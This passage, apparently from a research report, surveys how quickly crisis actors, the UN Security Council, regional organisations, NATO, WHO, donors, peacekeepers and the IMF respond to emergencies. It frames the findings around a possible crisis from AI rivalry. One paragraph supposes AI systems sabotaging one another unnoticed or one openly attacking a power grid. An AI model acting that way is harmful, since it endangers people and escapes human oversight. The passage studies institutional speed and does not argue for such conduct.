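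Differences in response time (TRGRESRA) across the three categories of decision-group size (SIZEDU) would be hard to interpret. Leaders probably keep the group small when they have little time, so small groups would have short response times even if their size did nothing to speed them up. A fair comparison would need crises of similar urgency, but the project has no direct measure of how many days leaders thought they had.

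Older breakdowns also go out of date. *A Study of Crisis* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 1997), the project's main book, covered 412 crises and 895 crisis actors up to 1994. The project has since added about 100 crises and corrected the coding of many earlier ones. Its newest volume, *A Century of International Crisis Behavior* (University of Michigan Press, 2026), has 20 chapters. None of their titles mentions response time, although the chapter on historical trends could discuss it. Readers can calculate the current distribution from the project's complete files, which are available for download.

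### Waiting or doing nothing

Researchers who study how enemies react to each other often use a different kind of record, a table with one row for each day or week showing what each side did. Klinenberg, Berman and Klor (2025), in *Timing is Everything*, a working paper from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, show mathematically how such tables can mislead. They open with President Biden's promise in January 2024 to answer a deadly attack on American troops in Jordan "at a time and in a manner [of] our choosing". Until the answer came, a daily table would have shown zeros for the American response, just as if Biden had decided to do nothing.

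Suppose country B answers every attack by country A with an attack of equal size, but waits one, two, three or four days, each equally often. A researcher who compares each attack with what B did the next day will find a full reply in a quarter of the cases and none in the rest, which averages 25 per cent of the force used against B. The second, third and fourth days each add another 25 per cent. Averaging therefore makes a single, full reply after a varying wait look like a weak reaction spread over four days.

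The error can even reverse the direction of the effect. Suppose B answers an attack of size 1 after one day and an attack of size 10 after three days, because a larger reply takes longer to prepare. B then strikes with force 1 the day after the smaller attack but does nothing the day after the larger one. A researcher who looked only at the next day would conclude that B becomes less aggressive the harder it is hit.

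As a remedy, Klinenberg and colleagues propose arranging the data by action instead of by date. The researcher removes the days on which a side was only waiting, then compares each act with the reply to it. In their simulations, this works well if the researcher can tell waiting from a decision not to respond, but a wrong guess also produces misleading results. To tell the two apart, they suggest asking whether the state had the means to respond at once and whether a later reply would still be recognizable as one. Their paper contains only theory and simulations, with no response times from real crises.

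ICB largely avoids confusing waiting with inaction, because its coders identify the response itself and then record its date. Its separate file on pairs of hostile states has one entry per pair per year, so it cannot show how fast one move followed another within a year. Even the main file can obscure this difference between waiting and inaction. "No response" is one of its nine categories of major response, and the codebook's example is Czechoslovakia's surrender in March 1939, when Hitler told its president that German troops were already in place around the country. A government with no chance to respond could therefore receive the same code as one that calmly decides not to.

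### Crises that are missing or that began earlier

Because TRGRESRA leaves out the time taken to recognise a crisis, the American figure for Cuba omits the two days before Kennedy's briefing and the earlier weeks in which Soviet crews were building the sites unseen. Crises that no leader noticed have no entry. The data probably lean towards events that are difficult to miss, since Sweijs and colleagues report that violent acts set off 41 per cent of the crises. An opening created by AI rivalry might be much harder to notice.

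A state can also believe itself to be in crisis when its adversary does not. The project's website describes a study that found 109 such one-sided crises between 1918 and 1994. In these cases the adversary has no trigger date or response time, even if it was slow to see what it had started.

The third condition, a high probability of fighting, leaves another gap. Leaders who deal with a threat so quickly that war never becomes likely do not enter the list, so some of the fastest successful responses may be missing. Iakhnis and James's dataset contains 86 cases of this kind, called near crises, from 1918 to 2015. In each, leaders perceived a threat and a finite time to respond but no increased danger of fighting, and the dispute never grew into a full crisis. The shortest include a dispute between the United States and China over a kidnapped embassy employee, on 26 and 27 November 1959. The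 longest is the British–Irish border dispute, which they date from 1971 to 1998.

Iakhnis and James assigned each month of the period to two researchers, who independently searched news archives for near crises. The team then discussed every candidate and dropped about half. After further research, only about a quarter of the rest entered the dataset. Iakhnis and James think near crises are scarce, compared with 476 full crises in the same years, because their definition covers only situations on the edge of a crisis. They may also seem scarce because a threat settled quietly in a few days leaves little for newspapers or historians to write about. The dataset gives start and end dates for near crises, some only to the month, but not the date of each state's response.

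ICBe, an event dataset that another team built from the project's written histories, divides crises from 1918 to 2017 into 18,783 events, or about 40 per crisis. Coders read each history sentence by sentence and recorded who did what to whom, when and where. They distinguished thoughts, words and actions, and they separated national leaders from officials and soldiers. This could help researchers study the recognition stage. Where a history gives both the date of a hostile act and the date a president learned of it, they can calculate the interval between the two, which TRGRESRA does not measure.

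Two experts who coded the same sentence agreed on a given detail about 65 per cent of the time, and two novices about 31 per cent. Agreement reached 73 per cent only after the team discarded details without enough support.

The intervals between events also depend on how much detail the historian included. A brief account of the Cuban crisis might have one event on 16 October, when Kennedy hears of the missiles, and the next on 20 October, when he chooses the blockade. The tapes and minutes from those days would add dozens of proposals, objections and changes of mind, many only minutes apart. The average gap between events would be much shorter, even though Kennedy took just as long to decide. ICBe is therefore more useful for studying the order in which governments acted than how quickly they acted.

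## Agreement among states: the UN Security Council and regional organisations

The crisis datasets measure how quickly individual governments respond. Some measures need several governments to agree, either because no single government can carry them out or because the others would resist a measure they had no part in. Shutting down rival AI systems with data centres in several countries could be one such measure. The United Nations Security Council has the widest legal power over such questions and can bind every UN member. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others that the General Assembly elects for two years.

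### From a request to a vote

A Council response usually starts with a request for a meeting, which any state or the UN secretary-general can make. The request goes to the Council's president, a post that rotates monthly among members. As Binder and Golub (2020) explain in *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council*, the president should call a meeting within fourteen days but has some discretion to hold back if members disagree. A member that objects to discussing the matter can force a vote on the agenda. The matter is then discussed if nine of the fifteen members vote for it, and the permanent members have no veto. China and Russia voted against discussing Zimbabwe in July 2005 and Myanmar in September 2006, but the Council discussed both.

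A Security Council meeting need not end in a decision. A decision requires one or more members to write a draft resolution, and UN Geneva's *The journey of a UN Security Council resolution* describes how a draft reaches a vote. The sponsor emails a rough "zero draft" to the other members and collects their comments by email, in person or on WhatsApp. Some diplomats send the text home for instructions. Disagreement over one word can delay the draft, as it did in December 2023 when members argued about using "ceasefire" in a draft on Gaza. When the sponsor has a final text, UN staff circulate it "in blue", and a vote usually follows within 24 hours. The draft passes if it gets at least nine votes and no permanent member votes against it. An abstention by a permanent member does not count as a veto.

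The formal steps can therefore take as little as a day, and persuasion takes up the rest of the time. If a veto blocks a draft, any nine Council members can send the matter to the General Assembly, where all UN members have a vote. This route dates from the Uniting for Peace resolution of 1950, and states used it 13 times up to 2022. Since 2022, a veto has also led automatically to an Assembly meeting. But on questions of war and peace, the Assembly can only recommend action.

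### How long civil wars wait

Binder and Golub measured how long civil conflicts took to reach the Council's agenda, using data on 276 episodes of fighting in 145 conflicts from 1990 to the end of 2016. They count the time from when an episode passes a threshold of 25 deaths in a year to the Council's first formal meeting about it. If the fighting died down before the Council met, or the Council had still not met about it by 1 January 2017, they treat the case as right-censored.

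Just under 30 per cent of the conflict episodes reached the Security Council's agenda. Libya's reached it in 2011, within six days of the uprising becoming an armed conflict, while Uganda's civil war did not reach it until 2006, after more than ten years. Binder and Golub put the average wait at just over three years. That figure is too low because they treat conflicts that had not reached the agenda by the end of the study as if they had reached it that day. They also count the wait only from 1990 for the tenth of episodes that began during the Cold War. For some episodes the wait was about 27 years, the longest the study could record.

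To explain the differences, Binder and Golub estimated how various circumstances changed a conflict's hazard of reaching the agenda. For quantities such as trade, the table shows the effect of a rise of one standard deviation, which measures how much cases typically differ from the average.

| Circumstance | Change in the hazard |
|---|---|
| One permanent member allied with the country at war | none for about six months, then 63% lower |
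| More than one permanent member allied with it | about 70% lower |
| A permanent member on its border | 80% lower |
| More arms from permanent members | 89% lower |
| More trade with permanent members | none in the first week, 78% lower after a month, 94% lower after a year |
| An elected member on its border | 40% lower |
| Four or more elected members allied with it | 214% higher |
| 212 more civilian deaths in a year | 67% higher |
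| 256,000 more refugees | none in the first weeks, 37–58% higher after a year |

Suppose half of a group of conflicts would normally reach the agenda within three months, and the hazard stays constant. If the hazard were 70 per cent lower, half would reach it within ten months, and if it were 80 per cent lower, within fifteen. The effects should not be multiplied together, because Binder and Golub estimated alliances, borders, arms and trade in separate models. The figure for several allies also combines two groups for which the evidence differs in strength. By their coefficients, the hazard is about 64 per cent lower with two or three allied permanent members, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and about 76 per cent lower with four or five, which is clearly significant.

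Permanent members apparently slow the process without casting a veto. They may persuade the state that wants a meeting to drop its request, or the president to leave the item off the agenda. Other members may also see little point in a debate they expect to end in a veto. Binder and Golub take the results as evidence that permanent members want to keep the UN out of their spheres of influence. They find that elected members with a war next door do much the same, though this result weakened in some of their checks. In most of the models, the hazard also fell by about 35 per cent when the elected members' general political views were one standard deviation further apart.

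Kroeker (2023), in *Where do Peacekeepers go?*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, found no significant effect of either permanent or elected members' interests on whether the Council first discussed a conflict in a given year. She did not measure how many days the Council took or account for how far members' views diverged. She notes that, despite these differences, she should have reproduced at least some of the earlier results. In her data, the Council was less likely to discuss a conflict when the government fighting it had strong armed forces. Strong states often have powerful friends, so the two studies may partly be measuring the same thing. Even so, the exact percentages in the table are less certain than they appear.

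The three-year average is a poor guide to sudden attacks by one state on another, because Binder and Golub deliberately left out wars between states. Many of the conflicts they studied grew slowly and killed few people at first, and the government concerned often didn't want other countries to discuss them. A state under attack usually wants a meeting at once, has an ambassador in New York to ask for it, and can name the hour the attack began. AI rivalry could resemble either kind of crisis. Sabotage between AI systems might build up unnoticed like a small insurgency, or one system might openly attack a country's power grid.

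### Meeting quickly and deciding quickly

The next table covers nine well-known crises, with time counted from the first attack or, for Rwanda, from the night the killing began. They are not a representative sample, and a wider search would probably find more attacks that the Council never discussed.

| Crisis | First Council meeting | First resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, June 1950 | about 1 day | about 1 day: calls on North Korea to withdraw |
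| Kuwait, August 1990 | under 1 day | under 1 day: demands that Iraq withdraw |
| Rwanda, April 1994 | 1 day | 15 days: cuts the UN force |
| Ukraine, February 2022 | already in session | 3 days: sends the matter to the General Assembly |
| Gaza, October 2023 | 1 day (closed) | 39 days: calls for humanitarian pauses |
| India and Pakistan, April 2025 | 13 days (closed) | none before the ceasefire |
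| Israel and Iran, June 2025 | same day | none before the ceasefire |
| Thailand and Cambodia, July 2025 | 1 day (closed) | none before the ceasefire |
| Iran, February 2026 | same day | 11 days: condemns Iran's attacks on its neighbours |

The Council met within about a day in eight of the nine cases, but it adopted a resolution on the fighting itself within a week in only two.

The Council acted quickly on Korea and Kuwait because no permanent member blocked it. In 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council over China's seat, so it was not there to veto action. In 1990 it joined in condemning Iraq, its former client. Two days after its first resolution on Korea, the Council recommended that members give the South military help. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council imposed sanctions within four days but did not authorise force until 29 November, 119 days after the invasion. Governments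 used those months to assemble an army and to try to make Iraq leave without a war, so the delay does not show that the Council was unable to move faster.

In Rwanda in 1994, the content of the Security Council's decisions mattered as much as their timing. Rwanda itself held an elected seat on the Council that year. The Council issued a statement the day after the president's plane was shot down. Its first resolution after the killing began came two weeks later and cut the UN force there from about 2,500 troops to 270. The Council did not approve a new force of up to 5,500 until 17 May, 41 days after the killing began, and few of those troops arrived before the genocide ended in July.

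Russia held the Security Council presidency in February 2022 and was chairing an emergency meeting on Ukraine when its invasion began. On 25 February it vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion. Two days later the Council called the General Assembly into emergency session by a procedural vote, which Russia could not veto, and on 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw. The demand was not binding. The Council adopted its first substantive resolution on the war on 24 February 2025, three years after the invasion began. It called for a swift end to the conflict and did not name Russia as the aggressor.

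The United States cast the decisive votes on Gaza. On 18 October 2023 it vetoed a Brazilian draft that had twelve votes in favour. In December it vetoed the draft whose wording members had argued over, although 97 UN members had co-sponsored it within 24 hours. The Council first demanded a ceasefire on 25 March 2024, 170 days after the Hamas attack, when the United States abstained.

In 2025, Israel and Iran fought for twelve days, and Thailand and Cambodia for about five. Both conflicts ended before the Council had agreed on anything. The India–Pakistan crisis had a slower start. Gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April, and the Council discussed the tension on 5 May, at Pakistan's request. Security Council Report's *India/Pakistan* (2025) explains that this was a closed consultation, which only Council members and UN officials may attend, so India was not present.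 The Wire reported that the talks lasted 90 minutes and that no statement followed. India launched missile strikes two days later, and a ceasefire came on 10 May. The matter had been on the Council's agenda since 1948, so a place on the agenda guarantees little.

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on Saturday 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at countries across the region. Reuters' *UN Security Council to meet on Saturday on Iran conflict* (2026) reports that Russia and China asked for a meeting, with support from France, Bahrain and Colombia, and that diplomats set it for 16:00 New York time that day. The meeting ended without joint action, according to The Nation Thailand's *UN Security Council split as US and Israel defend Iran strikes* (2026).

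Eleven days later the Council adopted Resolution 2817 by thirteen votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining. Bahrain had drafted the resolution, which condemned Iran's attacks on seven neighbouring states. The Online Citizen's *UN Security Council condemns Iran's attacks on Gulf states and Jordan* (2026) reports that 135 other countries co-sponsored the resolution, and that a Russian draft calling for a general ceasefire got only four votes, so no permanent member needed to veto it. AFP (2026) noted that the resolution did not mention the American and Israeli strikes that had started the war. The Council had agreed on the part of the conflict in which no permanent member was fighting.

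The resolution also did not stop the attacks. On 2 July the Council held another emergency session after Iran attacked Bahrain and Kuwait (Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026)). If implementation is complete only when the attacks stop, it was still incomplete after 113 days.

The Council's response time can vary even within one conflict. In a letter of 7 July 2026, Yemen's prime minister asked for an emergency meeting about the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of his country. The Council met six days later, on 13 July, according to Arab News' *Security Council members rally behind Saudi Arabia* (2026), although Britain, which leads on Yemen in the Council, supported him. In September it met two days after reports of new Houthi attacks on Saudi Arabia, according to Global Issues. The first interval is counted from a request and the second from reports of attacks, so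 they are not quite comparable.

The Council's ability to meet quickly is little reason to think it could use an opening created by AI rivalry. It has been slowest to decide when a permanent member was a party to the conflict or was protecting a party to it. The leading AI companies are American and Chinese, so a proposal to shut down their systems would directly affect two permanent members.

### Regional organisations and the value of friendships

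Regional organisations have fewer members, who often know each other's problems well, so they might be expected to agree sooner. Heidi Hardt timed four of them in *Time to React*, cited earlier as an example of a partial measurement: the African Union (AU), the European Union (EU), the Organization of American States (OAS), and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which includes the United States, Canada and Russia. In all four, any member could block a decision to send a mission.

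Hardt (2013), in *Keep Friends Close, but Colleagues Closer*, reports how long 70 civilian and military missions between 1991 and 2009 took to begin on the ground after the UN Security Council or the host government called for them. She also asked 50 ambassadors in interviews how often they talked to one another outside formal meetings.

| Organisation | Average months from request to start | Informal contacts per ambassador per week | Formal meetings |
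|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | 3.84 | 6.60 | twice a month |
| OAS | 4.28 | 6.20 | twice a month |
| OSCE | 4.49 | 6.22 | once a week |
| European Union | 6.17 | 5.38 | at least twice a week |

The Global Observatory reports that the book covers 61 missions, with similar averages. The EU was the richest of the four organisations and the slowest.

Hardt attributes faster agreement to trust among ambassadors. An ambassador will tell a friend privately how far his government is prepared to go, and may call his capital to argue for more flexible instructions. In a formal meeting, he is more likely to repeat his official position. About 91 per cent of the ambassadors said friendships with colleagues mattered significantly in their decisions, and 85 per cent said their most important negotiations took place outside formal meetings. The EU committee met every other day on average, which left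 its members little time or wish to see each other in the evening. They called one another colleagues, while ambassadors at the AU spoke of brothers.

One of her supporting cases is the EU's naval mission against Somali pirates, which Cyprus held up because it would not accept cooperation with NATO, of which Turkey is a member. The Cypriot representative's friendship with a colleague from eastern Europe helped them find a way round the problem, and the mission went ahead with the EU's own ships and aircraft. The Global Observatory retells a case from 2008, when Serbia threatened to end the OSCE's mission in Kosovo. Serbia's ambassador argued against her own government after getting to know other ambassadors at a regular women's lunch.

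The evidence for the averages is weaker than the evidence that friendships exist. The gap between the EU and the others had a significance level of 0.08, which means that a difference that large would turn up about 8 per cent of the time by chance if there were no real difference. Researchers usually want less than 5 per cent. The comparison of friendship with speed rests on only four organisations, and the EU ambassadors reported just one contact a week fewer than the others. The Global Observatory's reviewer objects that Hardt did not allow for the kind of mission, although sending a battalion takes more deliberation than sending a few civilian advisers. Ambassadors are also likely to overestimate the importance of their own informal work, such as conversations over lunch.

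Another problem is that the book explains only decision-making, as the reviewer complained, but measures the time until a mission started on the ground. The months in the table therefore include some of the search for troops and equipment, and a slow average might reflect governments that agreed quickly but could not find helicopters. The starting point of the measurement could also mislead, because an organisation that settles everything privately before the host government sends its formal request will appear fast.

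Binder and Golub's results for the Security Council suggest that national interests matter a great deal, while Hardt plays them down. Both could be right, because friendship between diplomats may save weeks when governments have not settled their positions but do nothing for a draft that Russia or the United States has decided to veto. Hardt mentions that the permanent members' representatives have held a private dinner every two weeks to talk openly, but those dinners did not prevent the vetoes over Ukraine and Gaza.

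Even the AU's 3.84 months would be too slow if the opening to act lasted only a few weeks. That figure includes the time peacekeepers take to arrive, and a decision about AI systems might not require moving troops. But trust has to exist before the crisis. A former American ambassador told Hardt that he built it in advance and called it "pre-emptive trust".

### NATO in 2001 and 2025

NATO, the military alliance of North American and European states, also needs all its members to agree, but it has responded to sudden attacks much faster than the organisations Hardt timed. The members' ambassadors meet in Brussels as the North Atlantic Council. Under Article 4 of NATO's treaty, any member that feels threatened can call for consultations. Article 5 treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all.

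NATO's ambassadors met on the evening of 11 September 2001. The next evening, about 30 hours after the first plane hit the World Trade Center, they declared that the attacks would fall under Article 5 if they were found to have been directed from abroad. The condition let nineteen governments commit themselves before anyone had proved who was responsible. American officials presented their evidence on 2 October, 21 days after the attacks, and NATO's secretary-general announced that the condition had been met. Two days later the allies agreed to eight measures that the United States had requested, including the use of their airspace and the loan of radar aircraft, which were patrolling over the United States by mid-October.

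The same event therefore has a response time of one day, 21 days or 23 days. The quickest decision committed no member to a particular action, because Article 5 lets each one choose what help to give. The United States began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October with British support and ran the campaign outside NATO's command. NATO's solidarity was useful to the United States but not necessary for its military action.

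In September 2025 the allies dealt with two violations of their airspace. About twenty Russian drones entered Poland during the night of 9 to 10 September, and Polish and Dutch fighters shot some of them down within hours. Poland asked for Article 4 consultations the next morning, and the ambassadors held them that day. On 12 September NATO announced Eastern Sentry, an operation to send more aircraft and air defences to its eastern flank. On 19 September three Russian fighter jets flew through Estonian airspace for about twelve minutes. Estonia asked for consultations the same day, but the ambassadors did not meet until four days later, when they warned Russia.

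The difference was partly due to timing. Poland's request came on a Wednesday, when the ambassadors already had a meeting scheduled, while Estonia's came on a Friday. A meeting on the Saturday would also have changed little, because the Russian jets had left long before.

The pilots did not wait for the ambassadors in either case. Italian jets on NATO's standing patrol over the Baltic had already intercepted the Russian aircraft, under rules the allies had agreed in advance. If the pilots had needed a new decision from all 32 governments, the twelve minutes would have passed before any ambassador arrived.

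## Health emergencies, aid and peacekeeping: time to declare and time to deliver

NATO's pilots could act at once because they already had aircraft, fuel and permission. Most international responses start without the resources they need. Once governments agree that a crisis deserves help, someone still has to find money, doctors or soldiers and get them to the right place, which can take longer than the decision did.

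### Declaring a health emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" under a treaty that binds nearly every state. Its director-general makes the decision and consults a committee of outside experts, but need not follow its advice. A declaration lets him issue recommendations, which governments may ignore. The main purpose of a declaration, according to AP's *WHO declares global health emergency over Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda* (2026), is to spur countries and donor agencies into action.

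| Emergency | First report to WHO | Declaration | From first report | From identifying the virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 days | about 138 days |
| Covid-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days | about 21 days |
| Mpox, spreading outside Africa | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 days | 77 days |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 days | 2 days |

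The response to the West African Ebola epidemic, the test case in *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations*, was slow at every stage. Researchers later traced the outbreak to a small child in Guinea who fell ill in December 2013, about three months before the government notified WHO. WHO took another four and a half months to declare an emergency, although laboratories had already identified the virus. The UN set up an Ebola mission 42 days after the declaration. An independent panel called the delays in declaring the emergency "significant and unjustifiable", as the Canadian medical journal CMAJ reported.

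One reason to hesitate was that WHO's only alarm was either on or off. Timothy Mackey, in the collection that Busby and colleagues edited, was among those who suggested an intermediate alert, which officials could have justified on weaker evidence.

WHO decided much faster on the 2026 Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency after consulting both countries (Belge, 2026, *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DR Congo, Uganda a global health emergency*) and before the emergency committee met (dpa-AFX, *Ebola Outbreak In Central Africa Declared International Emergency*). With Covid-19, he had waited a week for a divided committee to meet again.

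Recognising the outbreak was the slow stage this time. By most accounts, the first known patient, a health worker in the city of Bunia, developed symptoms on 24 April. Field tests there, which could detect only the more common Ebola virus, came back negative on 30 April. AP's *The Ebola outbreak started weeks ago, officials believe* (2026) reports that WHO heard on 5 May of an unknown illness that had already killed about 50 people, according to local reports, and that a laboratory in the capital, Kinshasa, identified the rare Bundibugyo virus on 15 May. WKYU's *This Ebola outbreak raises questions about when it all began* (2026) adds that samples had to travel to specialised laboratories through a region with fighting and poor roads.

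The declaration therefore came 23 days after the first known patient fell ill. The real interval is probably longer, because the first official announcement already listed 246 suspected cases and 65 deaths. Boghuma Titanji, an infectious disease physician at Emory University, took those numbers as a sign that the virus had been spreading unnoticed for a couple of weeks.

### After the declaration

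A quick declaration did not stop the epidemic. On 5 June, 19 days after the declaration, WHO and the African Union's health agency launched a joint plan with a request for $518 million (WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026)). Congo had 515 confirmed cases the next day. By 16 August it had 5,021, and the outbreak was already the second largest on record (Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026)). Tedros said the outbreak "had a big head start, and we are still playing catch-up". By 17 November there were 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths (WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026)).

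Confirmed cases therefore doubled about every three weeks in the summer and about every eleven weeks in the autumn. At the summer rate, each three-week delay in the response would have meant twice as many patients. These rates are rough because the number of confirmed cases also depends on how many people health workers can test.

The size of the epidemic does not prove that declaring early made no difference, because other factors made the outbreak hard to control. No vaccine or treatment had approval for the Bundibugyo virus, and Congo's health minister thought that its vague early symptoms kept infected people at home for longer. WHO named rising insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. Of the 720 people who died in the three weeks before WHO's November report, 452 died outside treatment centres. A slower declaration might have led to an even larger epidemic, but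 there is no way to test this.

Aid money also tends to arrive after an emergency is declared, and more slowly than donors promise it. Karen Grépin, a health policy researcher, found that a large funding campaign for the 2014 epidemic began only with the official declaration, as Park described for the science news site SciDev.Net. By the end of that year donors had paid $1.09 billion of the $2.89 billion they had pledged, or 38 per cent. When WHO declared an emergency over mpox in Africa on 14 August 2024, experts complained that the declaration did little to get tests, medicines and vaccines to the affected countries quickly. The first vaccines reached Congo 22 days after the declaration, and health workers there gave the first injections after 52 days.

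### Covid-19: how long governments waited

The Oxford Covid-19 Government Response Tracker recorded, day by day, when more than 180 countries closed schools, banned travel or ordered people to stay at home, and combined these rules into a score from 0 to 100. Most governments adopted strict measures within about the same two weeks in mid-March 2020, whatever the state of their own epidemics. The time from the virus's arrival to strict measures therefore varied widely, mainly because it had reached countries at different times.

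Britain ordered people to stay at home on 23 March, 52 days after its first confirmed cases, and India announced its national lockdown 54 days after its first. India acted much earlier in its epidemic, however, with only about ten deaths recorded compared with Britain's 335. New Zealand took 26 days from its first case and had no deaths when its lockdown began. Italy took about 17 days from its first local cluster to a national lockdown, but the virus had been circulating there for weeks before anyone noticed.

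On 16 March 2020, UK ministers asked people to avoid unnecessary contact, and a week later they made staying at home compulsory. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its November 2025 report that a compulsory lockdown on 16 March would have cut deaths in England in the first wave, up to 1 July, by about 23,000, or 48 per cent. It also thought that the government might have avoided a lockdown altogether if it had brought in milder measures sooner.

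Such a large effect is plausible because epidemics can grow exponentially. If infections double every three and a half days, they quadruple in a week, so a measure that stops growth a week earlier stops it at a quarter of the level. The Inquiry's estimate of the effect is smaller, probably in part because many people had already started to stay at home after 16 March. The 23,000 figure comes from a model that depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved under an earlier lockdown, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

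Officials who had the power to act on 16 March were unsure whether the public would put up with restrictions, and some feared that locking down too early would only postpone the deaths. They were not waiting for troops or money. In this case the decision was the slow part, and most people complied within days of the order.

### How soon donors promise help

Response times can be measured more precisely after sudden natural disasters, because an earthquake has an exact date and donors can't dispute that it happened. In *The Speed of Aid*, Fuchs and Siewers (2025) timed the responses of 43 donor countries to 516 emergencies in 128 countries between 2000 and 2022. They counted the days from the disaster, with the day it struck as day 1, until a donor first committed aid. They excluded pledges, which are less firm than commitments. A commitment doesn't show when aid was delivered, and UN records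 give delivery dates for only 7 per cent of the cases.

Japan took 15 days on average to make its first commitment, and the United States, the most active donor, took 21. Some donors were much faster after particular kinds of disaster. Indonesia averaged 4.5 days after earthquakes and Israel 7 days after storms, but India, the fastest donor after floods, averaged 14.5. After adjusting for deaths and the country's wealth, donors responded to earthquakes almost 12 days sooner than to floods, perhaps because earthquakes get more television coverage.

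Donors committed aid faster mainly in the deadliest disasters. In the deadliest quarter of disasters, about 5 per cent of donors that eventually helped had not committed by day 50, compared with at least 19 per cent in each of the other three quarters.

These figures make donors look faster than they were, because they cover only countries that committed something within 180 days, on average just 16 of the 43. An older study, *Emergency Aid 2.0* (Fuchs and Klann, 2012), found that rich and democratic donors committed faster than poorer and autocratic ones. Even rich donors took longer in the slower crisis of COVID-19. *Thoughts on the speed of international COVID-19 aid*, from DEval, Germany's institute for evaluating development aid, dates the first American commitment to 1 March 2020 and the first Japanese one to 5 March, 31 and 35 days after WHO's declaration.

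Donors responded faster to countries they traded with more. Compared with the quarter of cases with the least trade between donor and recipient, the wait was four days shorter in the second quarter, six days shorter in the third and nine days shorter in the quarter with the most trade. Donors also responded faster to their closest political allies and, more surprisingly, to countries that usually voted against them at the UN. Emergency aid needs little negotiation, so it is an easy way to approach an unfriendly government.

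Donors also reacted to one another. On any given day, a donor that had not yet helped had less than a 1 per cent chance of doing so. Each other donor that had made its first commitment in the previous three days raised this chance by about 0.3 percentage points, so three recent commitments would roughly double it. The increase was up to 1.2 points if the other donor sold the same kinds of goods to the recipient, and up to 2.8 points if that rival exporter was also the recipient's lead donor, the country with the longest and closest aid relationship.

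Fuchs and Siewers attribute this to commercial rivalry. They argue that a government that sees a competitor helping acts sooner because it fears losing goodwill and, with it, customers. The study compares donors on the same day of the same disaster, so a shared reaction to the news is unlikely to explain the result. They also found no sign that donors responded to commitments others had not yet made. The effect appeared mainly in aid given directly to governments, which are best placed to return a favour, and hardly at all among donors known for giving according to need.

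After the earthquake in Haiti on 12 January 2010, a Chinese rescue team arrived on the 14th, although China had no diplomatic relations with Haiti. A team from Taiwan, which Haiti recognised diplomatically, landed on the 16th.

Rivalry among donors speeds up aid because each donor gains by joining in. A government that shut down its own AI systems in a crisis would give its competitors an advantage, so others might be slower to follow it than donors are to follow a rival into a disaster zone.

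### Waiting for peacekeepers

The UN has no army of its own, so when the Security Council votes to send peacekeepers, the UN must ask member states for troops, agree terms with each, and find ships and aircraft to carry them. In 2000 a panel under the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi proposed that the UN should be able to deploy a traditional mission, which monitors a ceasefire, within 30 days of the vote, and a more complex one within 90. The UN adopted these targets, but in 2015 another UN panel found that deploying a contingent took about six months on average.

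Lundgren, Oksamytna and Coleman (2021), in *Only as Fast as Its Troop Contributors*, measured how long individual countries took to deploy troops to UN missions between 1991 and 2015. Governments were quicker if they depended on the money the UN pays for troops (now over $1,400 a month for each soldier), if they were exposed to the conflict's side effects, such as refugees crossing their borders, or if they did not need their parliament's approval to send troops abroad.

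The UN secretariat can improve its planning, then, and still wait for a vote in a distant parliament. The problem also grows with the number of contributors. Suppose that a mission needs contingents from five countries and that each has an 80 per cent chance of arriving within 90 days. If their delays are unrelated, the chance that all five arrive in time is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. Missions rarely need everyone on the first day, so a partial force may still be useful.

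The UN has since asked governments to keep some units ready to leave within 60 days, but a government that has pledged a unit can still refuse to send it.

### Emergency loans

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) already holds its members' money, so it does not have to wait for troops or donations. In *The Response Speed of the International Monetary Fund* (2013), Mody and Saravia measured the time from the start of a financial crisis to the start of an IMF programme. More severe crises were more likely to lead to a programme, and led to one sooner. Close political ties to the United States made a programme more likely, but sped up the response mainly in major crises. The IMF did not become reliably faster overall, but from the mid-1980s its response depended more on how severe the crisis was.

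Borrowers account for much of that time. A government may delay asking for a loan because the IMF attaches unpopular conditions. Mody and Saravia found that democracies used to delay but turned to the IMF sooner after the mid-1980s. McDowell (2017) therefore measured a later interval, from a country's formal letter of intent to the approval of its loan. The wait was shorter when banks in the IMF's five largest shareholder countries had more money at risk in the borrower.

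At its fastest, the IMF can approve funding within two weeks. South Korea asked for help on 21 November 1997, and the IMF approved a loan on 4 December. In March 2022 it approved $1.4 billion for Ukraine 13 days after the Russian invasion.

### Speed by design

Many international organisations have tried to shorten these waits by settling procedures in advance. This began in peacekeeping, which borrowed the idea of rapid deployment from armed forces in the 1990s, according to Eijking's *Time frames* (2026). WHO followed after the 2014 epidemic. Its members created an emergency fund with a target of $100 million, but paid for it with voluntary donations and refused to raise WHO's mandatory dues by 5 per cent.

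WHO now uses software to search news and other public sources for signs of an outbreak, and its staff compare the results with reports from health authorities, laboratories and clinics. They then rate the risk as low, moderate, high or very high. They can drop the matter, pass it on for grading, or refer it directly to the director-general as a possible international emergency. Once WHO has graded an event as an emergency, it can release up to $500,000 within 24 hours of approving a request. That money is useful in the first week, but it is about a thousandth of the amount requested in June 2026 under the plan for Congo.

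The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, has concentrated on gathering information. It flies drones over disaster areas and analyses the pictures with machine learning, which it says has cut damage assessment from weeks to hours.

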